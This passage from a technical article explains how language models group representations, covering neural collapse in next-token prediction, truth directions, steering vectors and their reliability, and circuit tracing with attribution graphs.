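| Please close the door | full stop | neither | making a request |

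Grouping by next token puts the Paris sentence with the request to close the door but not with the Lima sentence. Grouping by truth puts it with the Lima sentence and the sum but not with the Rome sentence. Grouping by task puts it with the Lima and Rome sentences. A claim that a model "clusters its classes tightly" could therefore be true for one grouping and false for another.

Some point-wise methods avoid the choice. The consistency score of Saha and colleagues, for example, compares single sentences across language models without grouping them.

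### Grouping by the next token

Predicting the next token is a classification task in which every token in the vocabulary is a class. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) tested whether neural collapse appears in this setting. They trained 230 models, with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters, on TinyStories. For each of the 29,233 distinct tokens in the dataset, they pooled the last-layer representations from every position where that token came next.

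The conditions for collapse were poor. The models had at most 1,024 dimensions, far too few for 29,233 equally spaced means. The classes were also very unequal in size, and the models trained for at most ten passes through the data. Wu and Papyan therefore also tested for two looser properties: the means spread evenly over a sphere, and each token's output weights are misaligned with that token's mean by a similar amount.

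They also trained 21 models of one size that differed only in the order of the training data, to see whether collapse went with lower validation loss when size stayed the same:

| Property | As models grow | Share of variation in loss explained at one size ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Small spread within each group | Improves, more with width than with depth | 0.19 |
| Means of equal length | Improves | 0.03 |
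| Equal angles between means | Mixed | 0.22 |
| Means spread evenly over a sphere | Improves steadily | 0.49 |
| Output weights point along the means | Barely changes | 0.32 |
| Similar misalignment for every token | Improves | 0.00 |
| Nearest mean agrees with the prediction | Mostly improves | 0.49 |

The second test matters because a property that improves as models grow may be a poor guide to which of two equally large models is better. Similar misalignment, for example, improves with size but has no relation to loss among models of the same size. Direct alignment is related to loss among models of the same size, but it does not improve with size.

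The 21 models were small and trained for one pass over the data, so these correlations may not hold for larger models. The correlations also do not show that collapse improves a model. *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness* (2024) applied similar measures to models that researchers had altered to reduce social bias, and found them more collapsed than the originals.

### Why full collapse is impossible

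More than half of the sequences in TinyStories begin with "Once upon a time", and a comma comes next in about three-quarters of these. The model computes the same vector for this context every time, but the vector belongs to the comma's group when a comma comes next and to another token's group when it doesn't. If every group had zero spread, the means of all these groups would equal that one vector, so they could not be distinct, let alone equally spaced.

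Different contexts don't collapse to exactly the same representation either. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that standard transformers almost surely give different prompts different representations at the last token. The proof rules out only exact equality, so two representations could still be too close for any practical measure to distinguish.

Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, group contexts in a different way that handles ambiguous ones. Two contexts belong to the same group if the same set of tokens can follow both, even if the tokens' probabilities differ. Suppose that only a comma or "there" can follow either of two contexts, with probabilities of 75% and 25% after the first and 50% each after the second. In their theory, the two representations come to point in the same direction as training continues,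 while a relatively small remaining part of each encodes the different probabilities.

This pattern appeared in a small transformer with a vocabulary of 104 tokens and about 400 distinct contexts. The theory assumes at least as many dimensions as tokens, but GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. In real text, long contexts rarely repeat, so most of them occur with only one next token.

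### How much of the variation is within a group?

*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) measured 14 pretrained models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It grouped the tokens into ten categories by clustering their means, then split the total variance near the output into three parts. In 13 of the models, 79% to 91% of the variance was among positions with the same next token. Differences between tokens in the same category accounted for 4% to 13%, and differences between categories for 4% to 12%. These shares did not change consistently with model size.

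This is hard to square with Wu and Papyan's finding that spread within groups falls dramatically as models grow. The models and texts differ, but the measures may explain part of the gap. For two tokens with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, Wu and Papyan compute

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{2\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2} \cdot \frac{1}{\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2}$$

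The first factor compares the spread with the distance between the means. The second gives extra weight to pairs with close means, but it makes the result depend on the size of the activations. If we double every activation, the first factor stays the same and the second falls to a quarter of its value. A model with longer vectors will therefore look more collapsed even if its groups overlap just as much.

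Abrahao warns about a measure of this form. An earlier version of the study, since withdrawn, used it and reported a 145-fold improvement with model size. According to Abrahao, a factor of 64 came from the difference in width alone, and the trend was flat or slightly reversed without the extra factor. Abrahao doesn't apply this criticism to *Linguistic Collapse*, where the agreement between nearest means and predictions, which doesn't depend on the size of the activations, also improved. But Wu and Papyan's result on spread needs checking with the first factor alone.

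Abrahao also shows that an average cosine of $-1/(C-1)$ between $C$ centred means is not evidence of equal spacing, because any centred means of equal length give this average. For example, if four means lie at (1, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, 0), two of the six pairs have a cosine of 1 and four have a cosine of −1, so the average is −1/3, the same as for four equally spaced means. To test for equal spacing, we have to check how much the cosines vary between pairs, as Papyan and colleagues did for images.

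### Does the leftover variation do anything?

For a pair of tokens, Abrahao proves that some variation must remain if the context affects the choice between them:

$$D \geq \frac{16\,\bar q\,(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\, I$$

Here $D$ is the average squared distance of the pair's representations from their joint mean, and $\bar q$ is the average probability of the first token when the choice is between these two. $I$ is the information the context gives about the choice, and $R$ is an upper limit on the distance between the two tokens' output weights.

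For example, suppose the tokens are "he" and "she", and the model gives "he" a probability of 0.9 in half of the contexts and 0.1 in the other half. Then $\bar q$ is 0.5 and $I$ is about 0.37 (using natural logarithms). If $R$ is 2, $D$ must be at least 0.37. If the model instead gave "he" a probability of 0.5 in every context, $I$ would be 0 and the representations could all coincide.

Abrahao checked 286 pairs of tokens and found that the variance of the difference between the two tokens' scores was typically 21 times the minimum the theorem requires. The proof covers only pairs. For larger categories, Abrahao found that in all 16 combinations of model and grouping, the token means lay further apart in categories where the choice of token depended more on context.

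However, the variation among positions with the same next token did not follow this pattern, and it is by far the largest part of the total variation. Abrahao interprets it as stored context. This is plausible, because a representation has to encode probabilities for thousands of tokens, not only the one that came next. "Paris" may be nearly certain in one context and one of twenty likely cities in another. But the theorem does not explain why this variation is so large.

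### Do categories fade during training?

At full collapse, the means would carry no information about which tokens are similar. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on artificial languages to see when this information disappears. In the simplest language, each input is a serial number, a shade such as "dark red" and a shape such as "small circle". The model has to predict one of eight labels, such as "red circle". The labels don't indicate that a red circle has more in common with a red square than with a blue square.

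The models' representations nevertheless reflected shared colours and shapes early in training. The representations later moved towards equal spacing, and both effects were stronger in the larger models. Zhao and colleagues found a similar early phase in two languages with simple grammars, but some of the structure remained at the end of training. Yang and colleagues found the same order for images, with content affecting the last layer before the labels did.

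These models saw the same examples up to 10,000 times, but a language model sees most of its text only once or a few times. Categories simply fade in the artificial languages, but Abrahao found a different pattern in the Pythia models, a family with public checkpoints from throughout training. The share of variance between categories peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand steps, then fell to about 6%. In four of the six model sizes, it then rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8.

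### Grouping by a concept

Concepts can emerge from next-token prediction because words with related meanings tend to appear in similar contexts. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) uses a table that marks which tokens (rows) can follow which contexts (columns), and finds the table's main directions of variation. In a small dataset about organisms, the first direction separates animals from plants and the second separates mammals from other animals. According to the paper's theory, the model learns these directions in order of importance without constructing the table.

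A researcher who already has a concept in mind can find a direction for it more simply. Collect representations of true statements and of false ones, and subtract one mean from the other:

$$v = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

For a new statement with representation $h$, the inner product $v \cdot h$ is a score for truth. This score is point-wise, although the direction $v$ is a class-wise result.

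Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used this difference as a classifier, which they call mass-mean probing. They conclude that sufficiently large language models represent the truth of simple statements along a line, and that the difference of means identifies this direction better than other linear methods. They also present causal evidence from changing the representations, which matters because a classifier can find information that the model never uses.

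*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) later described one way such a direction could arise. A one-layer transformer learned from text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones, so whether the text so far is true helps predict what follows. The model first memorised individual facts and only later separated true statements from false ones. Experiments with pretrained models supported this account, but they don't show that every language model forms the direction this way.

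A difference of means captures everything that differs on average between the two groups. True statements tend to be more common in ordinary text than false ones, so a direction that separates "The capital of France is Paris" from "The capital of France is Rome" could partly measure how likely the text is. We would need true statements that are surprising and false ones that people often repeat to distinguish truth from likelihood.

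### One direction, many inputs

Researchers also use such differences to change what a model does. They add a multiple of $v$ to its representations as it runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

In this role, $v$ is called a steering vector. Steering moves every input's representation by the same amount, but it can change the output by different amounts for different inputs. Suppose a unit in a later layer outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise, and steering raises that unit's input by 2. If the unit's input was 1, it becomes 3, and the unit's output rises by 2. If it was −3, it becomes −1, and the unit's output stays at 0.

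*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of steering on individual inputs. The effect varied widely within the same concept, and some inputs moved in the opposite direction to the one intended. Steering vectors often still worked on new kinds of prompt, but for several concepts a reasonable change in the prompt made them fail. For some concepts, spurious biases accounted for much of the variation between inputs.

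An invented example shows how a bias can reverse the effect. Suppose we build a steering vector for honesty from two-option questions in which the honest answer is usually option A. The difference of means will then partly encode "choose A". Say that steering raises the honest answer's score by 1 relative to the other answer, and option A's score by 1.5 relative to B. When A is honest, the honest answer gains 2.5. When B is honest, it loses 0.5. On a test with equal numbers of both, the average gain is 1.0, although steering made the model less likely to be honest on half of the questions. This is another case where the mean combines two different groups, which we can distinguish by measuring each input separately.

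*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines the data used to build a steering vector for signs that steering will be unreliable. Each training example is a pair of prompts, one with the behaviour and one without, and the difference between their representations is one estimate of the vector's direction. The study finds that steering works better when these differences point in nearly the same direction as their mean, and when the representations with and without the behaviour form clearly separate clusters.

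The mean difference alone doesn't show either property. If ten pairs each differ by 2 along one unit, their mean difference is 2. The mean difference is also 2 if seven of the pairs differ by 5 and three by −5. The average cosine between each pair's difference and the mean difference is 1 in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

The two signs can also conflict. Suppose that three prompts without the behaviour lie at 0, 10 and 20 along a line, and their partners with it lie at 1, 11 and 21. The individual differences are identical, but the clusters overlap almost completely because the topic of a prompt affects its position much more than the behaviour does. Both signs are therefore worth checking before using a steering vector. The study compares vectors from seven versions of the prompts, and its evidence is correlational. Even a vector that passes both checks needs testing on individual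 inputs.

### Tracing a single prompt

Steering vectors are computed from a group of inputs, while circuit tracing is used to find the intermediate steps that led from a single prompt to the model's output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, March 2025) introduced the current form of the method and applied it to simple behaviours of an 18-layer language model.

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. Single units in an MLP are often hard to interpret, so the method first trains a substitute called a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder approximates the MLPs with units called features, which are meant to be easier to interpret. The method then builds an attribution graph for the prompt:

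1. Run the prompt and record which features are active. Whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce goes into "error nodes".
2. Fix the attention patterns at the values they had on this prompt.
3. Calculate the direct effect of each input token, active feature and error node on each later feature and on the scores of the likely next tokens.
4. Group features with similar roles into "supernodes" and label them, usually by hand.

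For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Chicago is", whose answer is Springfield, an idealised graph might have an arrow from the token "Chicago" to a supernode for Illinois, and another from there to the output "Springfield". If the Illinois supernode adds 3 to the score for Springfield, a supernode for capitals adds 2, and the error nodes add 1, the graph explains five-sixths of these contributions, and the sixth from the error nodes is unexplained.

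Such a graph is evidence that, for one prompt, these features contributed to the answer in the substitute model while the attention patterns stayed fixed. To find out whether the original model depends on the same steps, a researcher has to intervene. The Python package *circuit-tracer*, which makes these graphs, also lets researchers set a feature to any value and observe how the model's output changes. If replacing the Illinois features with those for Texas changed the answer to Austin, that would be good evidence that the model looks up the state first.

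Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out part of the computation. The graph can show that information about Chicago reached the last position, but not why the model attended to "Chicago". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by explaining attention patterns in terms of pairs of interacting features and adding the results to the graph.

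An attribution graph, like the heat map for the watermarked carton, explains only one output, so it can't show whether the model handles this prompt in a typical way.

### From one graph to many

To make a claim about a task, such as naming state capitals, we need graphs for many prompts and a way to match their parts. Matching single features isn't enough, because a feature for Illinois may be active for Chicago but not for Dallas, where a feature for Texas has the same role. The graphs look alike only after we group both features under "the state". Supernodes could provide this match, but labelling them by hand takes too long for hundreds of graphs.

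Several recent projects automate this step:

| Work | How it groups features |
|---|---|
| *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* | Clusters features in finished graphs to reduce the labour of labelling |
| *ADAG* | Clusters features by their attribution profiles, then describes each cluster in words |
| Patel and colleagues | Gives descriptions of the features to a language model, which sorts them into supernodes |

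*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) starts from graphs made by other tools, while *ADAG* (2026) also makes the graphs. In its experiments, *ADAG* traces backwards from the scores of the most likely next tokens through the model's own MLP units, without a transcoder, and keeps only units whose contribution exceeds a threshold. The threshold makes the graph readable, but it could remove a step that the model spreads over many units with small contributions.

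Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tested their method on 100 prompts that require two steps, like the one about Chicago. The method found a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of them. By automated measures, its supernodes were as interpretable as those made by people. The count of 97 describes the group of prompts by adding up a separate result for each. It doesn't show that the model relied on the intermediate step in all 97 cases, because showing that would require an intervention on each prompt. The language model doing the sorting may also have learned that Chicago is in Illinois, which could make it more likely to report such a supernode.

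Patel and colleagues also annotated 1,000 graphs for completions of Wikipedia text and had a language model pick out interesting ones for people to review. This method searches through many point-wise results without combining them into one graph.

Another option is to compare graphs directly. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Willison describes an example from Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. This suggests that some steps do not depend on the language, but one prompt in three versions is a small sample.

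Averaging the graphs would bring back the problem of class means. If a model answers half of a set of questions by looking up the state first and the other half by recalling the capital directly from the city, the average graph would show both routes at half strength, although the model never used both on the same question. Counting how often each route appears, and how often the two appear together, would show that they occur on different questions.
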